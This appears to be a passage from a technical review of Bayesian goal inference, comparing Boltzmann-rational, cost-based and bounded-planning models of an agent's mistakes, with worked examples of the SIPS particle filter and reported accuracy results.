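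An invented version of the gem puzzle shows the difference. An agent stands in a corridor with one key, and each key works only once. A red gem lies eight moves ahead, behind two locked doors, and a yellow gem lies in the open. A locked storeroom four moves behind the agent holds two more keys. To get the red gem, the agent should first use its key to open the storeroom and collect the other two. Instead, it uses the key on the first door ahead. It can no longer reach the red gem, though it could still take the yellow one. When Alanqary and colleagues showed participants a similar run, the participants recognized that the agent wanted the gem behind the doors as soon as it unlocked the first one.

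### Scoring a goal by its cost

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, calculate the likelihood from two costs, both of which an ordinary planning program can supply. One is the cost of the cheapest plan that achieves goal G and includes the observed actions O. The other is the cost of the cheapest plan that achieves G without including them all. The likelihood depends on the difference:

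Δ = cost(G, with O) − cost(G, without O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

From one corner, Marta can reach the post office in four blocks by going north or six by going east, so Δ for going north is −2. With β = 1, the likelihood of going north is 0.88, the same as under the Boltzmann rule.

The method favours goals that make the observed actions likely over goals that merely allow them. Suppose Marta could be going to any of three shops, one due north, one to the north-west and one to the north-east. She first walks one block north, which is on a shortest route to all three. Avoiding that block would add two blocks to her trip if she wanted the shop due north, and none if she wanted either of the others. The likelihood of her first move is therefore 0.88 for the shop due north and 0.5 for each of the others. If the shops started out equally likely, the one due north now has a probability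 of 47%.

Ramírez and Geffner's newer method also tolerates inefficiency. Their earlier method accepted a goal only if the observed actions fitted an optimal plan for it. In one of their examples, an agent crosses a grid by a route that is not optimal for any of six possible goals. The earlier method would have rejected all six, whereas the newer one ranks them. After six moves, Δ is 3.17 for one goal and 0.83 for another, giving likelihoods of 0.04 and 0.30 when β = 1. By the eleventh move, the method clearly ranks the agent's true goal first.

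The method cannot handle a mistake that puts the goal out of reach, such as using the only key on the wrong door. Ramírez and Geffner derive their formula from a sum over all the plans for G that contain the observed actions, and they define a plan as a sequence of actions that achieves its goal. Any sequence that does not achieve G therefore has zero probability under G. Once the agent has opened the wrong door, no plan for the red gem contains its actions, so the cost of such a plan is in effect infinite and the likelihood is zero. Even an observer who had been 99% sure of the red gem would have to rule it out.

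The method therefore assumes that an agent always follows a plan that achieves its goal, even if the plan is wasteful. Ramírez and Geffner's own tests could not expose the problem, because they took every observed sequence from a plan that achieved the hidden goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapted the method and tested it on failed plans. In one run, the agent used up its key on the way to a blue gem, which left all three gems out of reach. The program had already ruled out the red gem, but then returned to rating all three as equally likely. In another run, the agent's goal was again the blue gem, but it could now reach only the yellow one, and the program inferred that the yellow gem was its goal.

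### Full foresight with random slips

A Boltzmann-rational agent can waste its key, because the Boltzmann model gives every action some probability. But the agent chooses as if it knew exactly how good or bad each action would be, so worse mistakes are less likely.

Suppose the agent loses a point for each move until it has the gem it wants, and the game ends after 100 moves. If it wants the red gem and goes to the storeroom, it will have the gem after about 16 moves, so Q is −16. If it opens the first door, it will keep losing points until the end, so Q is −100. With β = 1, the odds against opening the door are e⁸⁴ to 1. Alanqary and colleagues tried several values of β for puzzles like this, and the lowest, 0.125, best matched people's judgments. That value describes a very erratic agent, but the odds against it opening the door would still be about 36,000 to 1.

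An agent that wants the yellow gem loses much less by opening the door, only a few moves, so the observer must conclude that the yellow gem has become more likely. In the run that Alanqary and colleagues showed to people, the Boltzmann model lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow gem when the agent unlocked the door.

The size of the effect depends on the rewards the modeler chooses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their Boltzmann agent a reward of 1 for the gem, reduced by 10% for each move the agent had to wait. At that rate, a gem 16 moves away is worth only 0.19, so the agent loses less by putting it out of reach. With β = 5, the value they used for their failed runs, the agent would open the door 28% of the time if its only alternative were to head for the storeroom. That makes the mistake believable, though opening the door is still the worse choice for an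 agent that wants the red gem.

Discounting also caused a new problem. When a gem is far away, its discounted value is so small that the agent barely prefers one move to another, so the model predicts its moves less confidently than those of an agent near its gem. In one failed run, the program therefore favoured the gem that the agent could have reached soonest, although the agent had turned towards a different one. After the agent spent its key, it could not reach any gem, so every action was worth zero under every goal. The probabilities then stopped changing, and the program still rated the wrong gem most likely.

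Long detours are difficult for a related reason. Suppose Marta leaves the parcel at home and walks four blocks before she remembers it. The Boltzmann rule with β = 1 treats each block as a separate mistake with probability 0.12, so all four together have probability 0.0002, even though a single oversight would explain the whole walk. The rule also gives too little weight to her turning back, because under it agents undo their own moves fairly often by chance. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles, an agent went back for a key that it needed only for the blue gem, and the Boltzmann model still gave the yellow gem a higher probability.

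### The same assumptions in recent work

Researchers still use these likelihoods. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) studies a treasure hunt in which a player can pay to watch another player's moves. Its model of how people interpret those moves applies the Boltzmann rule to the estimated cost of the best plan that follows each one. This does little harm in the game, because the watched player is an expert who knows where everything is. Even so, people watched for slightly longer than the model predicted, and the researchers suggest this may be because they thought the expert's last move might be a mistake.

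Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, want robots to act in ways that make their goals obvious. To predict what an observer will infer, they divide the lowest cost of any plan for a goal by the lowest cost of any plan for it that includes the observed actions, then put this ratio into a Boltzmann formula. If no plan includes those actions, the second cost is infinite and the ratio is 0. An unreachable goal would then get the lowest possible score, but the formula would not rule it out.

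*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) breaks goals down into smaller tasks, so it is better suited to complicated undertakings. But its likelihood sums over only the successful ways of carrying out those tasks, so a record that fits none of them has a likelihood of zero.

*Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) describes cost estimates as the standard source of the likelihood in this line of research, but uses a different source. Its basic model still gives zero probability to any sequence of actions that does not begin a known plan for the goal. This suits the paper's purpose of helping a planning program find a plan that works, since the program should drop dead ends, but an observer inferring a person's goal needs to keep them because people sometimes take actions that lead to them.

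### A planner that stops looking ahead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' solution is to put a plan between the goal and the actions. The goal influences the plan, the plan determines the actions, and the plan may be a bad one. At each moment, the modelled agent goes through the following steps:

1. It checks whether it already has a plan for this moment and whether the world is as the plan expected. If so, it takes the next planned action without further thought.
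2. If not, it draws a search budget, written η (eta), which is the number of possible states it will examine before acting.
3. It searches ahead from where it is, trying out actions in its head and favouring states that seem to lead cheaply to the goal.
4. When it finds the goal or uses up its budget, it stops. The route to the last state it picked becomes its partial plan.
5. It carries out the partial plan, then starts again from wherever that has left it.

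The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution with two parameters, r and q. It can be pictured as an agent that, at each point in its thinking, either carries on with probability q or feels an urge to stop with probability 1 − q, and stops at the r-th urge. The average budget is r × q / (1 − q). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly used r = 2 and q = 0.95, for an average of 38 states. With those settings, about 12% of searches examine ten states or fewer and about 3% examine more than 100, so the same agent is sometimes hasty and sometimes careful.

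The search is a noisy version of *A\** (pronounced "A star"), a standard planning algorithm. For each state s that it could examine next, A\* calculates

f(s) = c(s) + h(s)

where c is the cost of getting to that state and h, the *heuristic*, is a quick estimate of the cost of getting from there to the goal. Ordinary A\* always examines the state with the lowest f. The noisy version chooses at random, with probabilities that favour low values:

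P(examine s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

This γ sets how noisy the search is and is unrelated to the reward discount factor, which researchers also call γ. The formula resembles the Boltzmann rule, but the randomness affects what the agent thinks about instead of what it does.

In the corridor puzzle, suppose h counts the moves to the red gem as though all the doors were open. At the start, c is 0 and h is 8. Each step along the corridor adds 1 to c and takes 1 off h, so f stays at 8, even beyond the first door. Each step back towards the storeroom adds 1 to both, so f is 10 after one step and 16 at the storeroom. (This leaves out the actions of opening doors and picking up keys.)

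With γ = 0.1, the search almost always goes down the corridor first. If the budget runs out just after the search passes the first door, the partial plan includes opening that door, and the agent opens it. With a larger budget, the search reaches the second door, where the agent would have no key left, and must return to the states it skipped. If the search gets as far as the storeroom and back, the agent discovers that it should use its key on the storeroom.

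The agent that wastes its key therefore does what it intended to do, following a plan that looked good as far ahead as it had searched. It makes the mistake because the irreversible action comes early in the search, which stops before reaching the consequence.

Some earlier models of short-sighted agents instead ignored any reward beyond a fixed number of moves. If the only reward is 16 moves away and the agent considers only the next 5, it has no reason to prefer any direction. The heuristic solves this by giving the agent a rough sense of direction even when its plan stops short of the gem. Limited planning can also be reasonable, because thinking takes effort and a long plan may need revising anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify these partial plans with *intentions*, citing the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on intention and planning.

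### What the parameters mean for behaviour

Each parameter describes a different way in which someone might plan badly.

| Parameter | What it controls | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| r | How many urges to stop it takes to end a search | At r = 1, very short searches are the most common. At higher values, searches are longer and very short ones become rare. |
| q | The chance of carrying on at each point | With r = 2, the average budget is 8 states at q = 0.8 and 38 at q = 0.95. |
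| γ | How randomly the agent chooses what to consider | At low values, it follows the most promising idea. At high values, its thinking wanders. |
| h | What the agent takes to be progress | It determines which mistakes tempt the agent. |

Both r and q concern persistence in thinking, so an agent with a small budget can still pursue the same gem indefinitely by making one short plan after another.

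The effect of γ is less obvious. In the corridor puzzle, the search first chooses between a state with f = 8 and one with f = 10. It picks the second about 2% of the time if γ is 0.5 and 27% of the time if γ is 2. Some noise could help the agent, because a wandering search is more likely to find the storeroom. But noise also makes partial plans end in unpromising places, and an agent with a high γ can look as if it has no goal.

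The choice of h matters most for interpreting failure. In some of their puzzles, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used *Manhattan distance*, the number of squares across plus the number of squares up or down. This ignores both walls and doors, so an agent guided by it may head towards a gem and find a wall in the way. Alanqary and colleagues used the walking distance through the maze, which accounts for walls but not doors, so their agent goes around walls but may use its keys poorly.

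For the puzzles with lettered blocks, both teams used estimates that leave out how one action can undo or obstruct another. An agent guided by such an estimate may put a block on top of one that it will soon need. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried counting the goal's unmet conditions. This gave the agent so little guidance that its behaviour was highly random, and its goals were hard to infer even when the observer's program assumed the same heuristic as the agent.

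An observer rarely knows any of these values. Alanqary and colleagues chose the values that made the program's inferences most like people's. For the gem puzzles, the best fit was r = 2, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, which means an average budget of 18 states. These values describe how people seem to assume others plan, and real agents may plan quite differently.

The model also assumes that the agent and the observer know the same facts about the world. The agent in the corridor knows there is a second door but does not think of it in time. To model an agent that wrongly believed the second door was open, the observer would need a model that included false beliefs.

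### What the wasted key shows

The following probabilities are invented to show how much the model of the agent can matter. The observer first considers the red and yellow gems equally likely goals, then sees the agent use up its key on the first door.

| Model of the agent | Probability of this if it wants red | Probability of this if it wants yellow | Posterior for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows a plan that works | 0 | More than 0 | 0 |
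| Full foresight with random slips | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Short-sighted planner | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

With full foresight and equal priors, which cancel out, the probability that the agent wants the red gem is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 0.17. Opening the door is a disaster for an agent that wants the red gem but only wastes time for one that wants the yellow gem, so the observer favours yellow. With the short-sighted planner, the probability of red is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02) = 0.95. An agent that wants the red gem will often open the door because it seems to bring the gem closer, while one that wants the yellow gem has little reason to go near the door.

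The mistake can stop counting against the red gem even if the observer thinks the agent probably planned ahead. Suppose the observer gives full foresight a probability of 90% and short-sightedness 10%, whichever gem the agent wants. The probability that the agent opens the door is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.049 if it wants red, and 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.047 if it wants yellow, so the posterior for red is 51%.

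The wasted key is informative because the model predicts a particular mistake for a particular goal. Assuming only that the agent is bad at planning would not have the same effect. If it planned so poorly that it opened the door 40% of the time when it wanted red and 30% when it wanted yellow, the posterior for red would be only 57%.

In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' failed runs, their program identified the blue gem as the agent's goal before the failure. The agent ignored two keys it needed and turned towards the first door guarding the gem, as a short-sighted planner would if that gem were its goal. The program's answer stayed the same after the key was gone. The Boltzmann and cost-based programs both failed to identify the blue gem on this run.

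### Confused goals, short-sighted plans and slips

Alanqary and colleagues added two sources of error besides short-sightedness, so their modelled agent can make mistakes in its goal, its plan or its actions.

An agent makes a *goal error* when it temporarily pursues something similar to what it really wants. For example, an agent that wants to spell "pear" with lettered blocks builds "paer", then notices and corrects it. In the model, the agent has an original goal, which the observer is trying to infer, and a current goal, which guides its planning. At each step, the current goal has a small probability of switching from the original word to a scrambled version, or back again if it is already scrambled. The best-fitting probability was 0.2, so a confusion would last five steps on average. The model leaves out goal errors in the gem puzzles because "get the red gem" is too simple to scramble.

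An observer whose model leaves out goal errors can draw the wrong conclusion from a spelling mistake. When the blocks spelled "paer", the Boltzmann model rated words such as "reap" as more likely goals than "pear", because "reap" takes fewer moves to reach. It scored the misspelled tower only by its distance from each word, and could not represent someone who thought the tower was already right.

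A *plan error* comes from the limited search described above. In the block puzzles, for example, the agent might stack a block on top of one it will need next.

An *action error* is a slip in carrying out a sound plan, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. In the best-fitting version, the agent has a 0.05 probability of replacing its planned action with a different one, chosen at random from those available. Someone who fumbles a block is as likely to drop it somewhere disastrous as somewhere harmless, whereas a Boltzmann-rational agent makes worse mistakes less often. After a slip, the agent has to plan again if the world no longer matches its plan.

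The same behaviour can fit more than one kind of error, but its length often helps to tell them apart. In an example from Alanqary and colleagues, someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for her keys may have taken one step too many. If she gets all the way to the bus stop before turning round, she more likely failed to plan ahead, because one bad plan can produce the whole walk, whereas it would otherwise take many slips in a row.

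The distinction matters less for small mistakes. In the block puzzles, the agent wasted only one or two moves on most of the short-sighted plans, and the Boltzmann model matched people's judgments well on those runs. Alanqary and colleagues suspect this is because random slips can easily explain such brief detours. Random slips are a much poorer explanation when one bad decision commits the agent to a long detour or uses up the only key.

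## Updating the inference after each action

An observer who models the agent as a short-sighted planner cannot see the agent's planning. When the agent in the corridor uses its key on the first door, the observer sees the door open but not the search that stopped too soon. The observer therefore has to allow for every plan the agent might have been following to work out how likely the move was under each goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate this calculation with *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS), a program that keeps a few dozen guesses about the agent's goal and plan and rescores them after each action.

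### The sum over hidden plans

For a goal g and a series of observations o, the posterior is

P(g | o) ∝ P(g) × Σ ∏ P(pₜ | sₜ, pₜ₋₁, g) × P(aₜ | sₜ, pₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁)

Here s is the true state, p is the agent's plan, a is its action and t is the time step. The four probabilities follow the order of events. An agent with goal g updates its plan, takes an action and changes the state, and the observer then gets a possibly inaccurate view of the new state. The ∏ multiplies these probabilities over all the time steps to give the probability of one complete history. The Σ adds up the probabilities of every history the agent might have gone through.

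There are far too many possible histories for the observer to add up their probabilities. If each search could end in any of 20 partial plans and the agent planned five times, each goal would have 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible histories. Even the probability of one history is hard to compute, because many different searches can end in the same partial plan, and the observer would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

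An earlier paper, *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (2017), dealt with this second problem by treating the planning program as a black box. One of its techniques compares histories so that the unknown probabilities cancel out, and another estimates them. SIPS also avoids calculating these probabilities. It runs the planner and keeps whatever plan comes out, so more likely plans turn up more often.

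### The algorithm step by step

SIPS is a particle filter. Each particle is a guess made up of a goal, a partial plan and a simulated history of what an agent with that goal and plan would have done so far.

1. The program draws a set of particles. Each one starts with a goal drawn from the prior, the known starting state, an empty plan and a weight of 1.
2. Before processing each new observation, the program checks whether a few particles carry most of the weight. If they do, it *resamples*, replacing the set with copies of its members, and then *rejuvenates* the copies by trying out changes to their goals and plans.
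3. It moves each particle's simulated world forward by one step, using the last action in that particle's history.
4. It checks whether the particle's plan covers the new situation. If the plan has run out, or the simulated world is not as the plan expected, the program runs the short-sighted planner to extend the plan. Otherwise it does no planning.
5. It reads the next action from the plan.
6. It multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the real observation, given the particle's simulated state.
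7. To get the posterior, it adds up the weights for each goal and divides by the total.

A particle's simulated agent continues from where its own plan took it, even if the real agent went somewhere else. If a particle predicts a left turn and the real agent turns right, the simulated agent will be in the wrong place at the next step too. The particle usually keeps losing weight until resampling drops it or rejuvenation gives it a better plan.

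### One update with numbers

Suppose an agent could want a red, yellow or blue gem, and the program has ten particles for each. The agent steps towards the door that blocks the way to the red gem. Six of the red particles predicted this step, as did one of the yellow particles and none of the blue ones. The program multiplies the weight of each particle that predicted the step by 0.95 and the weight of every other particle by 0.05. All the numbers in this example are invented.

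| Goal | Particles that predicted the step | Total weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red gem | 6 of 10 | 6 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.05 = 5.9 | 0.76 |
| Yellow gem | 1 of 10 | 1 × 0.95 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.4 | 0.18 |
| Blue gem | 0 of 10 | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | 0.06 |

One step has moved the red gem from a third to about three quarters. The seven particles that predicted the step now hold 85% of the weight, so the other 23 use up computing time and contribute little. The *effective sample size* measures this:

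effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is 30 when all 30 particles have equal weight and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Here it is 7.8² / 6.375, or about 9.5, so the 30 particles provide roughly as much information as 9.5 equally weighted ones.

A program that resamples when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles would resample now. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the threshold at a quarter, so their program would not resample yet. If only four red particles predicted the next step as well, the effective sample size would fall to about 4.4 and their program would resample too.

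### Resampling and rejuvenation

To resample after the first step, the program draws 30 new particles from the old ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and makes the weights equal again. On average, a particle that predicted the step gets 3.7 copies and one that did not gets 0.2. The new set will contain about 23 red particles, five yellow and two blue. The posterior stays about the same, but most of the particles now have plans that fit what the agent did.

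Resampling can only copy goals and plans already in the set, so SIPS also uses rejuvenation to introduce new ones. Rejuvenation uses *Metropolis–Hastings*, a standard method that proposes random changes and accepts or rejects each one so that the sample still represents the right distribution. SIPS makes two kinds of proposal.

The first gives a particle a different goal, favouring goals that seem close to the agent's latest position, and simulates a new history for it. Suppose a blue particle failed to predict the agent's step, and the program proposes red with a history that does predict it. This makes the observation 19 times as probable (0.95 / 0.05). If the agent is nearer the red gem, the program might propose red with probability 0.6 and blue with probability 0.1, so it multiplies 19 by 0.1 / 0.6 to keep red from gaining just because it is proposed more often. The result, 3.2, is above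 1, so the program accepts the change. The ratio for the opposite change, from that red history to the blue one, is 0.32, so the program would accept it 32% of the time.

The second kind of proposal keeps the goal and changes the plan. The program picks a moment close to where the particle's history diverged from the agent's actual one, and replans from there. Suppose a particle's goal is the red gem and its plan includes picking up two extra keys, but the agent walks past them. Replanning from that point may produce a hastier plan that ignores the keys, which explains the agent's mistake while keeping the red gem as the goal.

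Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed rejuvenation to infer goals from failed plans. But they found it hard to tune, and it can slow the program down because it requires more planning. They turned it off for their main accuracy tests, few of which involved plans that could fail irreversibly.

### Why planning as it goes saves computation

Bayesian IRL usually calculates the value of every action in every state, for every goal, before it can interpret the first observation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzle with keys has about 100,000 states and three possible goals, so the method has to calculate values for about 300,000 combinations of state and goal and revise each many times. Their puzzle about attacks on computer servers has about 10³⁰ states, too many to list.

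SIPS assumes that the agent also plans a piece at a time, so the observer can wait to plan until a particle's plan runs out. With 30 particles and an average search budget of 38 states, planning once for every particle means examining about 1,140 states. If a partial plan covers six moves, the program doesn't search again for that particle until all six are over. It also never plans from the many states that no particle reaches.

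The cost-based method of Ramírez and Geffner requires a lot of computation for a different reason. In the version that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested, the program computes a new best plan for every goal after every action. This takes longer as the agent moves away from most of the goals, because the plans for those goals get longer.

SIPS still has to do some planning as the agent moves, whereas Bayesian IRL only has to look up a probability after it has solved the puzzle. An observer watching hundreds of agents in the same small maze might therefore do better to solve the maze once for each goal.

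The savings also shrink when the list of goals is long. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* gives the number of states searched when simulating an agent for every goal as G × B × T, where G is the number of goals, B is the search budget at each step and T is the number of steps. With a budget of 100 and 30 steps, that is 9,000 states for 3 goals and 2.4 million for 800 possible words. The program that infers words reduces this number by considering only a few words at a time and merging particles that hold the same word.

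When the method proposes a new word late in the record, it must check that word against all the earlier moves. The total computation can therefore grow with the square of the record's length, although in practice reusing earlier calculations keeps it closer to proportional. Discarding old observations would avoid this problem, but it could lose evidence that an observer of a long undertaking needs.

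### How the method goes wrong

Resampling can remove the true goal by chance. If the agent in the worked example wants the blue gem, there is a 14% chance that none of the 30 new particles has the blue gem as its goal. Without rejuvenation, the estimated probability of that goal then stays at zero, however the agent behaves afterwards.

The effective sample size may not reveal this. If every remaining particle mispredicts the next move, they all lose the same share of their weight, and the effective sample size stays at 30. The average factor by which the program multiplies the weights is a better warning. It was 0.26 in the worked update, and it would be 0.05 if every particle mispredicted the move. A long run of such low values suggests that the program has dropped the true goal from its particles or never included it, or that the agent does not plan as the model assumes.

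With too few particles, the program can also miss the plan that explains a mistake. Suppose an agent wastes its key only when its search examines ten states or fewer, which happens in about 12% of searches. With ten particles for the true goal, there is a 28% chance that none of them has a short enough search. With 30 particles, the number Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used for each goal in their runs with failed plans, the chance is 2%. The simplest test is to run the program several times with different random numbers. If the runs give different answers, the program needs more particles or better proposals.

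The third problem is the allowance for observation noise, which determines how much weight a particle loses for a wrong prediction. This allowance also has to cover unexpected actions that were observed correctly, because the modelled agent always takes the action its plan specifies. Without the allowance, one unexpected action would eliminate a particle, even if the particle had the right goal.

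If the allowance for mismatches is too large, they barely affect the posterior. If the worked example used weights of 0.6 for a correct prediction and 0.4 for a wrong one, the posteriors would be 39%, 31% and 30%, although six red particles predicted the step and no blue ones did. The effective sample size would be 29 out of 30, so it would not reveal the problem. A posterior that hardly moves when the particles for different goals make very different predictions is a sign that the allowance is too large.

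Too small an allowance has the opposite effect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treated errors in the agent's position as normally distributed with a standard deviation of a quarter of a square, so a particle that is one square out gets about 1/3,000 of the weight of one in the right place. A particle with the right goal and route loses nearly all its weight if it runs one move late. The effective sample size will then drop sharply after many of the agent's moves, and the program will keep resampling from the few particles that still have much weight.

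### Later programs

Some later programs avoid sampling when the list of goals is short. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that infers a person's goal from both their actions and their spoken or written requests. Its tests involved at most 12 goals, so it kept all of them and updated each goal's probability exactly. It didn't need to sum over hidden plans because its limited search always gives the same result for a given goal and history, and the only randomness is in the person's choice of action. For longer lists of goals, the researchers suggest returning to particles.

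The program updates its inference about the person's goal using only what the person does and says. If an assistant treats its own inaction as part of a joint plan with the person, it may conclude that the person wants a gem that requires no help.

Ying and colleagues' program for puzzles with unusual rules also enumerates every possibility. Each possibility can combine a goal with the agent's beliefs, rewards and costs, so the list grows quickly. For example, four goals, six possible beliefs and three sets of costs give 72 combinations. The program stores the shortest paths it has already found, so finding paths from nearby states takes less computation.

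But the program scores actions by the true shortest path to the goal, not by a partial plan. Like Ramírez and Geffner's method, it would therefore rule out the red gem once the agent had wasted its only key.

In *Goal inference with Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filters* (2025), each particle is a guess about where an agent moving through continuous space is going. A *Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking something from noisy measurements, estimates the agent's position, so the program needs particles only for the possible destinations. A particle keeps the same destination until resampling discards it. The paper warns against averaging the particles, since the average may not match any predicted destination. If Marta might be going to the post office in the north or the market in the east, the average is a spot between them where she has no reason to go.

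*Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) uses the same kind of filter to model an adversary trying to infer an agent's destination. Each guess includes an arrival time, and the adversary assumes that the agent will reach the destination by then. This makes the inference easier, but it rules out the possibility that the plan fails.

Another way to save computation is to discard only goals that cannot rank among the best. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) infers the goals of several agents at once. It calculates an upper limit on the score of any member of a group of possibilities, and drops the group only if that limit is no higher than the scores of the best answers found so far. If the limit for each group is reliable, the method returns the same top-ranked answers as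 an exhaustive search, whereas resampling can lose the best answer by chance.

In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use particles to help a person steer a robot arm with a joystick. A language model proposes goals, such as opening the oven, and keeps proposing new ones as the person works. The program scores each goal by how closely the person's joystick movements match what the robot would do to achieve it. The 12 people who tried the system spent less time steering than they did without assistance, although the tasks took about as long overall.

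The program chooses the number of particles by estimating how much of the language model's range of suggestions it has already seen:

coverage = 1 − (goals proposed exactly once) / (all proposals)

It stops when coverage reaches 0.95, for example after 40 proposals in which two goals appear only once. It usually drops those two goals. But coverage measures how well the list captures the goals the language model would generate, which may not include what the person wants, especially if their goal is unusual.

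Two other rules make this less harmful. If the person's movements go against every proposed goal, the robot stops helping and the language model takes the failure into account in its next suggestions. The program also caps each goal's probability at 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. Three observations that each favour a single rival by 3 to 1 can then make the rival more likely, whereas it would take nine if the goal's probability had reached 0.9999. The result is no longer an exact posterior for one fixed goal, but it suits a person who opens the oven and then changes goals. SIPS, by contrast, assumes that the agent has the same goal throughout the record.

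## Testing inferred goals against known goals and human judges

Researchers test goal-inference programs in two main ways. In an *accuracy test*, the experimenter knows the agent's goal and checks whether the program finds it. In an *agreement test*, the experimenter compares the program's inferences about the goal with those of people who watched the same actions.

A program can agree with human judges and still be wrong, because the same misleading actions can fool both. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* measured both agreement and accuracy for its program that guesses words from stacks of lettered blocks. The version that matched people best kept only two candidate words at a time and gave the true word an average probability of 0.15. A version that kept ten gave the true word 0.18 but matched people slightly less well. The researchers preferred the two-word version because they wanted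 to explain how people think, but the ten-word version is the better choice for an observer who wants to know the word.

Some researchers instead test how well a program predicts behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) infers both a reward function and how far ahead people look. In two simulated road tasks, its method matched people's behaviour in new episodes more closely than a version that assumed unlimited foresight. But good predictions don't show that the program found the right reward function, since many reward functions produce the same behaviour.

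### How often SIPS finds the goal

In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS, their program that infers goals by simulating short-sighted planners, on four puzzles. Three were the puzzles with keys, lettered blocks and computer servers, and in the fourth a taxi delivers a passenger. Some agents followed the best route. The others were short-sighted planners with the same settings that SIPS used in its simulations, so SIPS had a more accurate model of them than an observer could expect to have of a person.

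The researchers compared SIPS with two versions of Bayesian IRL, both using the Boltzmann rule. The ordinary version estimated the value of states drawn at random from the whole puzzle. The other had access to all the test runs in advance and concentrated on the states in them, which would be impossible with a live agent. The table shows the share of runs in which each program ranked the true goal first when the run was three quarters complete.

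| Puzzle | Possible goals | SIPS | Ordinary Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with the runs in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, Keys and Gems | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Block Words | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Intrusion Detection (servers) | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The ordinary version did no better than chance in the gem and server puzzles because it ran out of computation before working out the states' values. It could finish in the taxi puzzle, which has only 125 states. There, SIPS led 0.53 to 0.33 a quarter of the way through the run, but the ordinary version beat it late in the run. The large gaps in the other puzzles are therefore good evidence that SIPS needs less computation, but weak evidence that it models the agent better.

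Ranking the true goal first is also a crude measure of success, because an assistant deciding whether to fetch a key for someone needs an estimate of how probable the goal is as well as which goal is most likely. A quarter of the way through the gem puzzle, SIPS already ranked the true gem first in 74% of runs, but gave it an average probability of only 0.37, barely above the initial one third. Three quarters of the way through, the average was 0.61. At that point, the version of Bayesian IRL with advance access ranked the true gem first more often than SIPS did, but gave it an average probability of only 0.42.

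In a supplement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also report results for a cost-based program adapted from Ramírez and Geffner. On the runs by short-sighted agents, it ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in every puzzle at the three-quarter point, scoring 0.83 to SIPS's 0.70 in the gem puzzle, for example. But it cannot infer that the red gem was an agent's goal once the agent has wasted its only key.

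Its scores did not suffer, according to the supplement, because most of the puzzles do not allow irreversible failure. The accuracy scores therefore provide little evidence about failed plans, which were a main reason for building SIPS. The evidence about failed plans comes from two worked examples, in which SIPS identified the true gem and both rival programs did not, and from comparisons with human judges.

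### How long the programs take

In the gem puzzle, SIPS took an average of 3.3 seconds to start and 0.7 seconds for each further action. Ordinary Bayesian IRL took 55 minutes to start and then 0.12 seconds per action. In the server puzzle, SIPS took about six minutes to start and Bayesian IRL took about five hours. SIPS was slower to start only in the small taxi puzzle, where it took 13 seconds and Bayesian IRL took two.

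These times are only roughly comparable because the researchers ran the programs on different computers and wrote them in different languages. The number of states each program examined is a fairer measure. In the gem puzzle, SIPS examined about 2,100 states and ordinary Bayesian IRL 250,000. The cost-based program ran on the same computer as SIPS and took up to 30 times as long per action. In the server puzzle, which had 20 possible goals, it took more than six minutes for each action of an efficient agent, while SIPS took 12 seconds.

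### When the agent plans differently from the model

Since no observer knows exactly how a person plans, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested SIPS on agents that did not match its assumptions. The scores are again the share of runs in which the true goal ranked first at the three-quarter point.

| Agent | Doors, Keys and Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted planner with the expected settings | 0.73 | 0.87 |
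| Planner with a much smaller search budget (8 states on average instead of 38) | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Boltzmann-rational agent | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Optimal agent | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Human players | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The lowest score was 0.43, for the erratic Block Words agents that judged their progress by counting the goal's unmet conditions. SIPS scored only 0.37 when it assumed that they planned this way.

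The results for human players are encouraging because SIPS had no information about how those players planned. Five people each played 15 rounds of each puzzle, with a goal the experimenters assigned. But the experimenters recorded a player's moves only if the player achieved the goal, and players could end a round if the goal became unreachable. The scores of 0.79 and 0.73 therefore apply to people who succeeded, perhaps after some detours, and don't show how well SIPS would do with people who failed.

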